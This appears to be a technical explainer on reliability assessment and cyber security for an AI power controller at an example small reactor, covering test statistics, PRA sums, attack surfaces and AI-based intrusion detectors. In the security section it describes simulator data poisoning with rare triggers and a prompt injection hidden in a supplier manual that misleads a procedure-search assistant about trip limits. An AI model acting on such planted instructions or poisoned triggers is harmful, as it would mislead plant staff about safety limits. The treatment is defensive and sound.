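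For the AI power controller, the developer must first choose what counts as one test. The controller's individual selections are too closely related to count as separate tests, but two-day runs with randomly drawn grid requests and starting conditions can be independent. The Framatome networks took about 20 seconds per run, so 4,603 runs would take about 26 hours. If no run broke the limit, the developer could claim fewer than one breach in 1,000 runs, or fewer than about 0.18 breaches per year of continuous load following. This figure would be useful in a PRA if the simulator is right.

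**After a failure during the tests**, developers might want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to count the failure along with the earlier successes and assume that the fix changed nothing. By the formula for one failure, a claim of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 6,640 tests in total. If the failure came at test 500, about 6,140 tests remain, compared with 4,603 after a restart. In this simple count, restarting requires more additional tests if the failure came after about test 2,000, so a cautious assessor would ask for whichever number is larger. Assuming that the fix changed nothing can still be too optimistic for a neural network, since retraining can make it worse.

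**Biased demands** can make the count of passed tests meaningless. Suppose nine in ten real demands on a protection system follow a turbine trip and one in ten follows a slow rise in power. If the system fails only by missing 2 per cent of the slow rises, its true failure probability is 1 in 500. But if testers simulate only turbine trips, it can pass all 4,603 tests, and they will claim a failure probability no more than half the true value.

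Simulator error has a similar effect. If the simulator misrepresents one real demand in 1,000 badly enough to hide a failure, 4,603 tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 2 failures per 1,000 demands, and more tests cannot bring it below 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the simulator's error rate exactly either, so the developer has to estimate it from plant measurements.

### Very low rates and the use of prior evidence

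In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA and Littlewood and Strigini at City University in London separately argued that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Level 4 in continuous use requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes 460 million failure-free hours of testing, or about 52,500 years. A thousand identical copies running in parallel would still need about 52 years.

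A failure-free operating record is weaker evidence of future reliability than people expect. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then observes one year without a failure, the probability that the next year will also be failure-free is only 1 in 2, and the probability that the next ten years will be is 1 in 11. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites Littlewood and Strigini on the same difficulty and uses Bayesian inference to estimate the probability of catastrophic robot failures from failure-free runs.

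Bayesian methods start from a degree of belief and update it with test results. The belief can rest on evidence other than tests, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or careful development. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the probability *F* that a program contains no faults at all. If a faulty version would fail with probability *q* per demand, the chance of surviving *n* demands is

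*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. An assessor who is justifiably 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults can therefore be at least 90 per cent sure that it will survive any number of demands.

The obvious objection is that an optimistic assessor can get any answer by choosing a suitable starting belief. *Conservative Bayesian inference* limits this. The assessor states only the belief that the evidence supports, and the method assumes the least favourable possibility for everything else. For a system that is fault-free with probability *F*, the least favourable possibility is that any faulty version fails just slightly more often than the bound, because such a version is the hardest to expose. After *n* failure-free tests, confidence in the bound is then

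*F* / [*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Reaching 99 per cent confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 37,500 tests if *F* is 70 per cent and about 24,000 if *F* is 90 per cent, modestly fewer than the earlier 46,050. Confidence here means an assessor's degree of belief, whereas in the earlier figure it limits how often the test procedure would pass a system that is no better than the bound.

Doubt about the tests can limit how confident an assessor can be in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70 per cent sure has no faults. If the assessor also sees a 5 per cent chance that the tests are so alike that all would pass or fail together, the paper's formula keeps confidence below about 93 per cent, however many tests the system passes. To raise that limit, the developer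 would have to find different tests.

Sometimes the conservative answer is that the evidence supports no confidence at all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* defends such results as showing which unfavourable claims the evidence has not ruled out.

This approach suits the guard and the protection system better than the AI. The guard is a short program that engineers can check line by line, so claiming a 70 per cent chance that it has no faults may be defensible. Nobody can credibly claim the same for a network that learned its behaviour from examples. A formal proof can provide strong prior evidence, but only for the property it covers, such as never moving the rod out when power is well above the requested level.

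### The sum for the whole plant

At the example plant, the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. With conventional control there is one demand every two years. If the AI controller raises this to two a year, the rate of unprotected events, in which power passes its limit and the automatic trip fails, rises in proportion (all invented figures):

| Case | Demands a year | Unprotected events a year | Average interval |
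|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| AI control, independent protection | 2 | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| AI control, 1 demand in 1,000 also disables protection | 2 | 0.0022 | About 450 years |

An unprotected event is not yet an accident, since the crew can still trip the reactor by hand and passive cooling may be enough. But AI control reduces the margin that these layers provide. If this sequence is to cause fewer than one core damage accident in a million years, a figure some SMR designers claim for the whole plant, the remaining layers can fail in no more than 1 in 50 unprotected events under conventional control, or 1 in 200 under AI control.

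The developer could try to restore the original rate by improving the protection system to one failure in 40,000 demands, but demonstrating that reliability would take about 184,000 failure-free tests. Making the AI cause fewer demands is much easier.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the AI and the protection system do not fail independently. Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the protection system works as well on demands caused by the AI as on any others. A shared power sensor that drifts low would give both systems a false reading. If this fault accounts for even one demand in 1,000, unprotected events become eleven times as frequent, and the fault causes nine-tenths of them.

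The example plant has separate sensors, but a technician could calibrate both sets with the same faulty instrument. The AI could also cause an unfamiliar kind of demand, for example by leaving its rod in a position the accident calculations did not cover. The PRA should therefore use the probability that protection fails given that the AI caused the demand, which may be far higher than the average failure probability from tests of the protection system.

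### What operating experience shows

For the NRC study, Idaho National Laboratory examined whether US plant records could supply failure rates for digital control equipment. Liu and Ma searched 1,580 reports that plants had to file with the NRC between 2016 and 2023, and confirmed 43 digital failures, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. Digital equipment caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips. Reports of digital failures rose from five a year to eight while the total number of reports fell by more than half, so the digital share rose from 1.4 to 5.6 per cent.

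These figures provide a rough check on the example. The US has had about 95 reactors in recent years, so 340 trips in eight years is about 0.45 per reactor per year, close to the assumed 0.5. Digital failures caused about one trip every 40 reactor-years. An AI that added 1.5 demands a year would therefore trigger the protection system about sixty times as often as all the digital equipment at an average US reactor, although many of those reactors still rely heavily on analogue equipment.

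The digital failures most often involved turbine and feedwater control, which are closer to the AI power controller's job than protection is. Nearly half of the software failures came from errors in design or modelling and another quarter from wrong settings, and an AI controller could have both problems.

The study also examined 636 probable digital failures in an industry database that goes back to 1997. The cause was unknown for 88 per cent of the hardware failures and 61 per cent of the software failures. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) concludes that the data can help analysts identify what might fail but cannot yet support routine reliability estimates. The records often lack the number of devices, their operating hours or the number of demands on them, so analysts often cannot calculate failure rates.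 By contrast, the older figure for a protection relay is based on about 24 failures in 974,417 demands.

Evidence on common-cause failure is mixed. An EPRI review of events from 1987 to 2006, summarised in the NRC study, found that 27 of 49 events in safety-related digital systems involved a defect present in redundant channels, but none disabled a whole system. The one potential software failure of that kind came from a self-testing feature that could have blocked a safety signal under certain conditions. This is encouraging, but real demands on safety systems are so rare that a serious shared defect could go unnoticed for years.

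*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes common-cause failures as important contributors to risk in nuclear PRAs, which mostly represent them with a few numerical parameters. The simplest is the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. The NRC study gives several values for digital equipment. A Norwegian offshore handbook suggests 0.03 for hardwired safety logic and 0.07 for standard industrial controllers, EPRI proposes 0.05 for digital systems that follow its engineering method, and one reactor case study uses 0.17 and 0.21 for two kinds of processor. In an analysis of a safety injection system, raising the factor from 0.01 to 0.2 made the system's calculated unavailability about 25 times as high, so an analyst's choice of beta factor can change the estimate more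 than years of work on the components.

A beta factor also represents only some of the ways an AI could defeat several layers. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of digital common-cause failure. An internal one disables redundant copies of the same equipment, such as identical AI trip channels. An external one spreads from a digital system to other equipment, functions or operator actions, as when the AI controller moves its rod and weakens the shutdown. They recommend modeling the external kind explicitly, step by step, instead of including it in a general factor.

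### When a bound on consequences is better

A failure rate is useful when the target is modest, the failures are visible and the tests resemble real operation. The AI controller's effect on the demand rate meets these conditions fairly well. If the plant runs for 9.2 years without an AI-caused demand, its owner can claim with 99 per cent confidence that the AI causes fewer than one demand every two years on average. Twelve identical plants could collect that evidence in about nine months, if they run under similar conditions and their fuel covers the same range of ages.

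When there is no comparable evidence for rare, hidden or untested failures, the developer can assume that the AI fails and calculate the consequences. Liu and colleagues list bounding cases among the ways to represent a single digital weakness that could affect several plant functions. At the example plant, the rules could require the crew to switch the AI off after two AI-caused demands in a year. Total demands would then average at most about 2.5 a year, and unprotected events would stay below 0.00025 a year, whatever the AI's true failure rate. The bound requires no data on the network, but it holds only if the protection is independent and the crew can tell which demands the AI caused.

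A vendor's reliability figure often fails a simple arithmetic check. If a vendor claims one dangerous failure in a million hours, an assessor can ask how many independent tests support it. Ten thousand simulated days without a failure would support, at 99 per cent confidence, a claim of no more than one failure in about 52,000 hours, which is about twenty times weaker. An assessor can also convert an accuracy figure into a number of errors. At 99 per cent accuracy, the power controller's 3.2 million selections a year would include 32,000 errors.

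Very low failure estimates usually come from multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. A developer might combine an AI that fails once in 1,000 runs, a guard that misses one error in 1,000 and a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands, and estimate one unprotected event in ten billion runs. If a shared fault defeated all three once in a million runs, the true rate would be 10,000 times higher than the estimate.

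An overly precise failure estimate is another warning sign. One case study in the NRC review reports a software failure probability of 0.000187, but the wider analysis relies on assumed data, which according to the review is a barrier to using it in licensing. An assessor should also question any figure that stays the same when the developer retrains the network or the plant starts following a different pattern of demand.

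## Protecting the AI and its data from cyber attack

The failure rates in a PRA describe faults that occur by chance. At the example plant, an unprotected event requires an AI error and a failed protection system at the same time, which might happen once in 5,000 years. An attacker who controls both systems can cause one at any time. Nobody can estimate how often someone will try, so security engineers assume that an attacker has taken over a piece of equipment, work out the harm to the plant, and put most of their effort where the harm would be greatest.

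### A security assessment, step by step

For the example plant, the assessment has five steps:

1. List everything that the AI depends on or could affect, including data and files.
2. For each item, list the people and connections that could reach it.
3. Assume that an attacker succeeds, and work out the worst effect on the plant.
4. Rank the items by that effect and choose controls, starting at the top.
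5. Test the controls, and repeat the assessment whenever the plant or the AI changes.

*Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide from the US regulator, the NRC, provides much of the detail. For the second step, it lists physical access, wired links, wireless links and portable devices such as memory sticks, and it treats the supply chain separately. For the third, it assumes that an attack succeeds once the attacker gains access. This assumption is harsh on the developer, but it avoids disputes about how skilled attackers are.

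| Asset | Who could reach it | Worst effect on the plant | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings of the guard and protection system | Technicians, maintenance laptops, calibration tools | Nothing stops a harmful rod movement in time | High |
| Sensors that the AI reads | Technicians, anyone who can open the cabinet | The AI moves its rod the wrong way until another layer acts | Medium |
| Model file and update channel | The supplier, whoever brings the update | The attacker chooses the AI's proposals | Medium |
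| Training data and simulator | The developer's staff, stolen cloud accounts | A hidden flaw that the tests also miss | Medium |
| Remote link | Anyone who breaks into the remote centre | False power requests or loss of contact | Medium |
| Cloud service for the pump-fault predictor | The provider, stolen passwords | Missed or invented pump faults | Low if inspections continue |

Protecting the guard's settings is a higher priority than protecting the AI itself. Engineers have already calculated what happens if the AI steps the rod out 360 times an hour, and the result is the same whether the cause is bad training or an intruder. But that calculation depends on the guard's settings.

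The choice of controls also depends on how soon an attack can cause harm. Some attacks cause harm directly, so the plant needs strong barriers against them. Others cause harm only when a separate event occurs, which gives the crew time to find them. For example, if an attacker secretly disables the protection system just after its monthly test, and the plant needs that system once every two years on average, the chance that it will be needed before the next test is about 4 per cent. But an attacker who also controls the AI can create that need, so no single laptop, password or employee should be able to change both the AI and the protection system.

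The NRC guide's analysis has three levels. Engineers first ask whether the plant's physical design already prevents serious harm. If it doesn't, they look for ways to deny the attacker access, such as banning wireless equipment or locking a cabinet in a protected room. These measures must work without any action by staff or by a digital system. Engineers use active controls, such as intrusion detection, only for the attacks that remain.

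Testers then try to defeat the controls on a duplicate of the equipment, never on the running plant. They can try to load an altered model file onto the AI's computer and check that the computer rejects it, or erase the computer and time the crew restoring it. People who did not design the controls should judge the results.

### Attacks on learned software

Any digital plant has to deal with stolen passwords and infected laptops. Machine-learning software also gives attackers ways to cause harm without breaking into the plant.

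An attacker can poison the training data, adding or changing examples so that the model learns a harmful response to a rare condition. The power controller was trained in a simulator, so its attacker would target the simulator's code and the reward. If the attacker picks a trigger that occurs in one simulated run in a million, the 4,603 random runs that supported the developer's reliability claim would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. The developer can restrict who may change the data, record where each batch came from, and store a *hash* of each file (a short code, calculated from the file's contents, that changes if anyone alters them). But a matching hash shows only that the data has stayed the same since the hash was calculated. The developer can also train a second model on another team's simulator and compare the two, though a difference between them may not be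 due to an attack.

Attackers can also craft inputs to mislead a sound model. The toy network from the testing programme moves the rod out whenever power is steady and less than 0.5 points above the request. If power is steady at 1 point above the request and an attacker lowers the reading by 0.6 points, the network moves the rod out. A conventional controller with the same threshold would do the same. Networks with many inputs are also vulnerable to tiny changes that add up. If a score combines 1,000 vibration readings with a weight of 0.01 each, moving every reading by 0.1 shifts the score by a full point, and nobody checking a single reading would notice.

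For small networks, formal verification is a good defence because the proof also covers the inputs an attacker would choose. For larger networks, developers can train the model on crafted inputs, although this helps mainly against the kinds of attack they anticipated. They can also give the model fewer inputs.

**False and replayed readings** are an older threat, but they are more serious when a controller acts every ten seconds without a person's approval. In a replay, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back later, when the plant's real readings are different. Sensors can attach a code to each reading, calculated from the value, the time and a secret key, so that the controller rejects old or altered messages. The code doesn't help if someone has tampered with the sensor itself, because the sensor will then attach a valid code to a false value.

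Crews can also check for a replay attack by moving a rod slightly at a random time. A step worth 0.01 of the delayed-neutron fraction should raise power by about 1 per cent almost at once, and a recording won't show the rise. An attacker with an accurate digital twin could calculate the expected response and fake it, which is a good reason to treat the twin as sensitive.

A supplier may deliver a tampered model without knowing it. Its parameters could be altered, and files in some formats can run code when opened. The plant should accept only formats that hold plain numbers rather than code, check the supplier's digital signature, and confirm that the file's hash matches that of the version engineers tested. If an attacker tampered with the model in the supplier's systems before the supplier signed it, the signature will still be valid. The plant should therefore repeat its own acceptance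 tests, and a fleet owner should install a new model at one plant first.

Attackers can compromise a supplier's tools as well as its models. The NRC guide gives the example of a digital calibration instrument that is compromised before delivery and then wrongly sets an analogue safety system, which has no software of its own to attack.

Language-model assistants cannot reliably separate the text they are reading from the instructions they should follow. An attacker could hide an instruction in a supplier's manual that makes the example plant's procedure-search assistant present an old trip limit as the current one. Filters catch only familiar wording. A stronger defence is to limit what the assistant can do if it follows such an instruction. It should search only controlled documents and be unable to send messages, issue work orders or change files. A technician could still believe a wrong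 answer, so staff need to open the official document and check its revision number.

### Zones and one-way links

None of these defences is complete, so nuclear plants also control how far an intruder can get. Engineers divide the plant's computers into zones according to the harm that each could cause, and apply stricter protection to the more important zones. At the example plant, the zones might be:

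| Zone | Contents | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protection system | Sends data out, receives none |
| 2 | Guard, backup controller, rod drive | Receives the AI's proposals and the grid request in a fixed format |
| 3 | AI power controller | Receives plant data, sends proposals to zone 2 |
| 4 | Maintenance computers, pump-fault predictor, procedure search | Receives copies of plant data |
| 5 | Offices, suppliers, cloud services | No direct route to zones 1 to 3 |

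The AI has its own zone because engineers will change it more often than they will change the guard, and each change is an opportunity for an attacker. Each message from the AI to the guard can contain only one of the three allowed actions, a time, and a code.

A data diode enforces the one-way rule with hardware. One common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back along it. But the diode does not stop attacks brought in on a memory stick or a technician's laptop, and it does not check whether the data passing through it is accurate. The plant also still needs a way to bring in updates, and that route deserves at least as much attention as the diode link.

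### What the rules require

US plants come under one of two cybersecurity rules. The older, 10 CFR 73.54, applies to existing reactors. Under it, the owner must identify and protect the digital equipment that performs safety, security and emergency preparedness functions, along with the systems that support that equipment. In 2010 the NRC's commissioners extended the rule to equipment on the turbine side of the plant that could affect radiological safety.

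The newer rule is 10 CFR 73.110, which the US government's online code publishes as *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It belongs to Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026. Part 53 lets a plant follow either rule. Under 73.110, the owner has to prevent cyberattacks from causing two consequences:

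- a failure of the digital functions that keep off-site radiation doses from an accident below set limits
- a failure of the digital functions that the plant's physical security depends on.

Protection has to match the possible consequences of an attack. The owner needs a written plan and the ability to detect, delay, respond to and recover from an attack. People independent of the cybersecurity programme must review it, and the owner must evaluate any change to protected equipment before making it. If the protected equipment includes an AI controller, the owner would also have to evaluate a retrained model before installing it.

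If engineers show that no cyberattack could cause either consequence, the draft guide reduces the programme to five basic duties: analysing changes, training staff, managing cyber risks, reviewing the plan and keeping records. But the guide assumes that attackers can take over digital functions, so engineers cannot use a digital protection system by itself to show this. The example plant would have to rely on passive cooling, analogue equipment and other independent layers of protection.

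A plant can comply with 73.110 and still be an easy target for attackers who want money or disruption. The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, the earlier version of the guide, does not count an attack on a supporting system as an adverse impact if it only makes a safety system act properly. An attack on the AI that ended in a correct trip would probably fall outside the rule for the same reason. But the example plant would lose 2,400 megawatt-hours of output for each day of shutdown, worth $192,000 at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, and a remote town might lose its only large source of power. The owner has to decide separately how much protection that risk deserves.

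Both rules may change. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" in 73.54. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms meant the same in practice, so this edit alone would probably change little. The accompanying draft guide would open 73.110 to plants licensed under the older Parts 50 and 52. This could matter more, because an SMR developer could then use the consequence-based approach without a Part 53 licence.

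The same proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders at a plant and let some owners rely on police. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could dramatically weaken their defences against terrorists. The change would also affect cyber security, because a plant with few guards depends more on its digital alarms and its link to the police. The NRC guide already ranks detection equipment as the largest contributor to the risk of a cyber-assisted break-in. In *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the NRC scheduled the final rule for 23 November 2026, so developers should check which text is in force.

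Other countries use similar ideas. The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques at Nuclear Facilities* covers whole sites, and a companion volume covers control and protection equipment. Among the International Electrotechnical Commission's standards, IEC 62645 sets requirements for a plant's cybersecurity programme, IEC 63096 lists controls, and IEC 62859 deals with conflicts between safety and security, such as a password screen that delays an operator in an emergency. The UK's ONR judges operators against its Security Assessment Principles, which describe the outcomes it wants and leave the methods largely to the operator. None of these documents was written specifically for machine-learning software.

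### Isolation and remote operation

Remote operation conflicts with the simplest defence, which is to allow no inbound connections. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026), a summary of Part 53, notes that the new framework contemplates remote operation and smaller crews, but the draft cybersecurity guide suggests banning remote access to close off a route for attackers. A developer can reduce the conflict by deciding exactly which inbound traffic is necessary.

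If the distant centre only monitors the plant, a data diode is enough. If it also sets the plant's output, the inward link can be limited to a single number, the requested output. The guard accepts this number only if it is between 50 and 100 per cent of full power and changes by no more than 1 percentage point a minute. An attacker who seized the link could still swing the plant from full to half power and back about 14 times a day, which would wear the rod drive and disturb the grid. A local limit of two swings a day would prevent most of this. Direct rod commands from the centre would give an attacker far more freedom, and they add little if the plant has a working controller on site.

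An intruder could use a remote trip button to disrupt the grid, even though shutdown is the safe direction for a reactor. If one centre runs twelve plants of 100 megawatts each, the intruder could take 1,200 megawatts off the grid within seconds. Separate keys for each plant would make this harder. Each plant also has to stay safe when the link fails, because cutting a cable takes less skill than forging a message.

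Work at the research reactor PUR-1 provides some evidence that secure remote links are practical. Idaho National Laboratory says its July 2026 remote-control test built on secure reactor communications demonstrated in 2025. The Purdue team measured a delay of under half a second for encrypted signals, which would be acceptable for a controller that acts every ten seconds. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages or altering them unnoticed in transit, but it gives no protection if an intruder controls the computer at either end, and the July test involved computers in three states. The laboratory's announcement describes no attempt to attack the link, so the test does not show how well the link would resist an intruder.

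### Attackers who use AI

The NRC guide notes that cyberattacks have become more frequent and more sophisticated. AI tools add to this by helping attackers search code for flaws, write convincing messages to staff and try many approaches at once. Operators of a remote SMR can no longer assume that it is too obscure to attract a skilled attacker, because an attack may take less of an expert's time.

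Better attack tools make access more likely wherever a route exists, and even an isolated plant has suppliers, contractors and laptops that could provide one. They also shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. A plant that installs updates once a year could be exposed for months, so it should know in advance which connections it can cut when someone announces a serious flaw. Better tools still cannot send data backwards through a diode, and they do not change the consequence ranking, which already assumes that an attacker who gets access will succeed.

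### Tracing a false power reading

Suppose an attacker makes the AI's power reading 5 percentage points too low while the example plant runs at full power. The AI reads 95 per cent and proposes a step out.

The first defence is to compare the AI's reading with the guard's, since the two come from separate sensors. If each reading can be wrong by 2 points, untampered readings can differ by 4, so the alarm threshold has to be above 4 points. The alarm catches the 5-point shift at once, but would miss a 3-point shift.

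The guard doesn't depend on that alarm. It blocks any step that could take power past 105 per cent. In the cautious calculation used to set its limits, one step worth 0.01 of the delayed-neutron fraction multiplies power by about 1.03 within ten seconds. A step from 100 per cent could therefore take power to 103 per cent, so the guard allows it. The real rise is much smaller because heating of the fuel and water limits it, and the AI, still reading a low value, requests more steps. Once true power reaches about 102 per cent, another step could take it past 105 per cent, so the guard blocks the step and gives control of the rod to the backup controller. The backup uses the guard's sensors and brings power back to 100 per cent. If the guard had failed, the protection system would have tripped the reactor at its own, higher limit.

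The guard is less useful at night. If the grid needs 70 per cent power and the AI's reading is 5 points low, true power settles near 75 per cent, far below any limit. Independent evidence of the error would then come from measurements of the heat carried by the coolant or from the grid company's electricity meter, both of which would be too high.

A more patient attacker would target the calibration that all the sensors share. Plants normally adjust their neutron detectors to agree with a *heat balance*, a calculation of reactor power from the flow and temperature of the water. If someone falsified the flow measurement so that the calculation came out 5 per cent low, technicians following procedure would turn down the detectors for the AI, the guard and the protection system. All three would read 100 per cent while the reactor ran at about 105, and the high-power trip would come late. The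 protection system's temperature and pressure limits would still work, since they don't use the neutron readings. The electricity meter would show about 105 megawatts instead of 100, so the procedure should require technicians to compare the heat balance with the meter before they adjust any detector. If the two differ by more than 2 per cent, technicians should leave the protection channels alone until someone has explained the difference.

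## Using AI to detect cyber attacks on a reactor

A program can cross-check a plant's readings every second, much as technicians check the heat balance against the electricity meter. Researchers at Purdue University have trained models to do this using data from PUR-1. Such a detector shortens the time between a break-in and the crew's response if the crew can trust its alarms, but it doesn't keep an attacker out.

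### Telling an attack from a fault

The detector has to distinguish attacks from equipment faults and from normal events such as a reactor trip. In 2003, a computer worm at the US plant Davis-Besse made a safety display inaccessible for five hours. In 2006, malfunctioning equipment at another US plant, Browns Ferry, led an operator to shut down the reactor manually. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) points out that both incidents involved excessive network traffic and unresponsive devices. The crew still needs to know the cause, because after a fault they can repair one device and trust the rest, whereas after an attack any other reading may also be false and the intruder may still be active.

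Network traffic and the physics of the plant provide different clues:

| Event | Network traffic | Plant readings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trip | Normal | Change together, as physics predicts |
| Stuck control rod | Normal | Agree that the rod has not moved |
| Drifting sensor | Normal | One disagrees with the rest |
| Faulty network equipment | Flood | Agree, but may arrive late |
| Flooding attack | Flood | Agree, but may arrive late |
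| Falsified readings | Often normal | Some disagree with the rest |

Even with both kinds of evidence, faulty network equipment can resemble a flooding attack, and a drifting sensor can resemble a falsified one. To tell a fault from an attack, the crew needs further details, such as which computer sent the traffic.

### The live-reactor experiment

Dahm and colleagues built their experiment around one scenario, in which an operator presses the trip button and the reactor keeps running. They did the work for the NRC, which published the project's final report, *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues, 2024).

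The team recorded 67 plant signals and 11 network signals between August 2022 and June 2023. The normal plant data contains 13.4 million values, or about 56 hours of data with each signal read once a second. The two publications give different totals for the normal network data, equivalent to about 16 hours in the 2024 report and about four hours in the 2025 paper.

They simulated eight events: a trip that works, a trip blocked by an attack, a trip blocked by a malfunction, false data in one, two or three signals, and a light or heavy flood of network traffic. Combinations of these events produced 14 system states, 13 of them abnormal.

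The team simulated trip failures by editing recordings of PUR-1 at power so that someone appeared to press the trip button every 20 seconds for 26 minutes. To simulate falsified data, they pasted in readings from real trips, so that the neutron count seemed to fall as it should. They carried out real flooding attacks, using security-testing software to raise the traffic between the reactor's network and an outside computer from 30 packets a second to 870 or 24,000.

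The detector has three levels, each answering one yes-or-no question about the latest 20 seconds of data. The third operates only if the first finds something abnormal. The team compared five standard algorithms and chose *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees by vote. Each tree is a chain of simple tests on the signals. The team then tested the detector on events like those in its training data, and on a new combination of a flood and false data in two channels that had not been tampered with in the training data.

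| Question | Familiar events: found | Familiar events: false alarms | New events: found | New events: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the plant readings abnormal? | 1,246 of 1,252 | 0 of 37,560 | 1,179 of 1,540 | 0 of 29,952 |
| 2. Is there a flood of traffic? | 355 of 355 | 0 of 10,668 | 557 of 557 | 0 of 10,668 |
| 3. Has someone falsified the readings? | 930 of 930 | 0 of 310 | 1,541 of 1,541 | 5,981 of 5,981 |

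When the team combined the three levels on familiar events, the detector made two errors in 11,023 cases. But only three of those cases contained false data without a flood, and only six contained a flood alone.

The results on new events better indicate how the system would perform in a real attack, which is unlikely to match the training data. On those events, the first level missed 23 per cent of the abnormal cases, and the third classified everything as falsified. One possible reason for the better results on familiar events is that successive 20-second samples share 19 seconds. If the team shuffled the samples before splitting them into training and test sets, the test data would have been nearly the same as the training data.

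The experiment also provides little evidence that the system can tell an attack from a fault. The "malfunction" data was a copy of the blocked-trip data with a different label, so the third level learned to separate falsified readings from genuine ones. If an attacker blocked the trip without falsifying any readings, the third level would classify the event the same way as a broken switch.

The perfect score for floods on new data came only after a correction. At first, the second level classified every new case as normal. The team inspected the decision trees and found that the model was relying on the temperature of a computer's processor, which happened to be higher when they collected the normal data and was high again during the new attacks. Small differences in room temperature had misled other models. Chatzidakis and colleagues found such errors in the decision trees and random forests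 but missed them in the other three algorithms. This is a strong argument for using a simple model, at least as a check on a complex one.

Chatzidakis and colleagues assume that a model trained on one reactor will not work on another, because noise and missing values depend heavily on how each system is set up. A power plant also has many more signals, and the number of possible combinations of events grows exponentially with the number of signals. The report adds that nobody has agreed what level of performance would be acceptable at a nuclear plant. Dahm and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could not reach the field sensors or the AI, but a plant owner cannot assume this. They expect widespread deployment to be years away, and the NRC presents the project as an example of exploratory research. The method could still transfer to the example plant, whose developer could stage the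 same events during commissioning and train a new detector on the results.

### Catching a replay with physics

Replayed readings are hard to recognise one at a time, because each was genuine when the attacker recorded it. A physical model helps because it predicts how the readings should change together.

Suppose the rods drop and remove reactivity equal to five times the delayed-neutron fraction. By the formula used to set the guard's limits, neutron power should fall almost at once to 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17 per cent of its earlier value. If the display still reads 100 per cent, the reading is false, however accurate the display has been in the past. The gap between the expected and displayed values is far larger than the 9.2 per cent average error of PUR-1's digital twin. For a single small rod step, the detector would have to compare readings from just before and after the step instead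 of relying on the twin's absolute prediction.

The model must also start from a signal the attacker has not falsified. According to Theos and colleagues, the PUR-1 twin automatically starts its model of fast power changes when measured power changes by more than 0.5 per cent a second. A replay of steady readings would never start that model, so a replay detector should start its prediction from the trip button or the rod commands.

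Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, replaced the physical equations with an autoencoder. They trained it on nine signals from normal operation at PUR-1, using recordings of 47 power cycles and 24 trips. They simulated an attacker who hides a trip by repeating 20 seconds of steady readings five times in one to six signals.

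Every second, the autoencoder reconstructs the last ten seconds of readings. During the replay, some signals show a shutdown while others show steady power. This combination was not in its training data, so the reconstruction error rises. A modified SHAP method then looks for the false signals by replacing each signal with its expected behaviour during a trip and measuring how much the error changes. If the error falls sharply, that signal is probably false.

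The method correctly flagged 95 to 99 per cent of the length of each replayed signal. It could not identify any replayed signals in roughly the first ten seconds of the attack, before the true and false readings had clearly separated, and it continued to flag them for about ten seconds after the attack ended.

The result depends on favourable conditions. The attacker never falsified the three signals that show whether each rod is moving, so the detector always had some true information. An attacker who replayed all nine signals from one earlier recording would produce consistent data that only an outside source, such as the electricity meter, could contradict. The method also requires knowing how the event should look, which is easier for a trip than for an unfamiliar fault. Vasili and colleagues did not aim to distinguish replays from sensor malfunctions in any depth.

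The accuracy figures understate the importance of the alarm threshold. Each test recording lasts about 800 seconds, with 100 seconds of attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 87.5 per cent of the time. With one signal replayed, the autoencoder was right 96 per cent of the time at the chosen threshold but only 88 per cent at the next higher setting, hardly better than never raising an alarm. At the chosen threshold, it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of normal readings. If that rate held, it would pass about 2,600 false detections a day to the SHAP stage, which would have to reject nearly all of them.

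### The false-alarm sum

Suppose the example plant's detector checks for an attack every minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the crew receives about 526 false alarms a year. If there is one real attack a year and the detector finds it, only 1 alarm in 527 (about 0.2 per cent) is true.

| False alarms per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
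|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 526 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 53 | 2% |
| 0.0023% | 12 | 8% |

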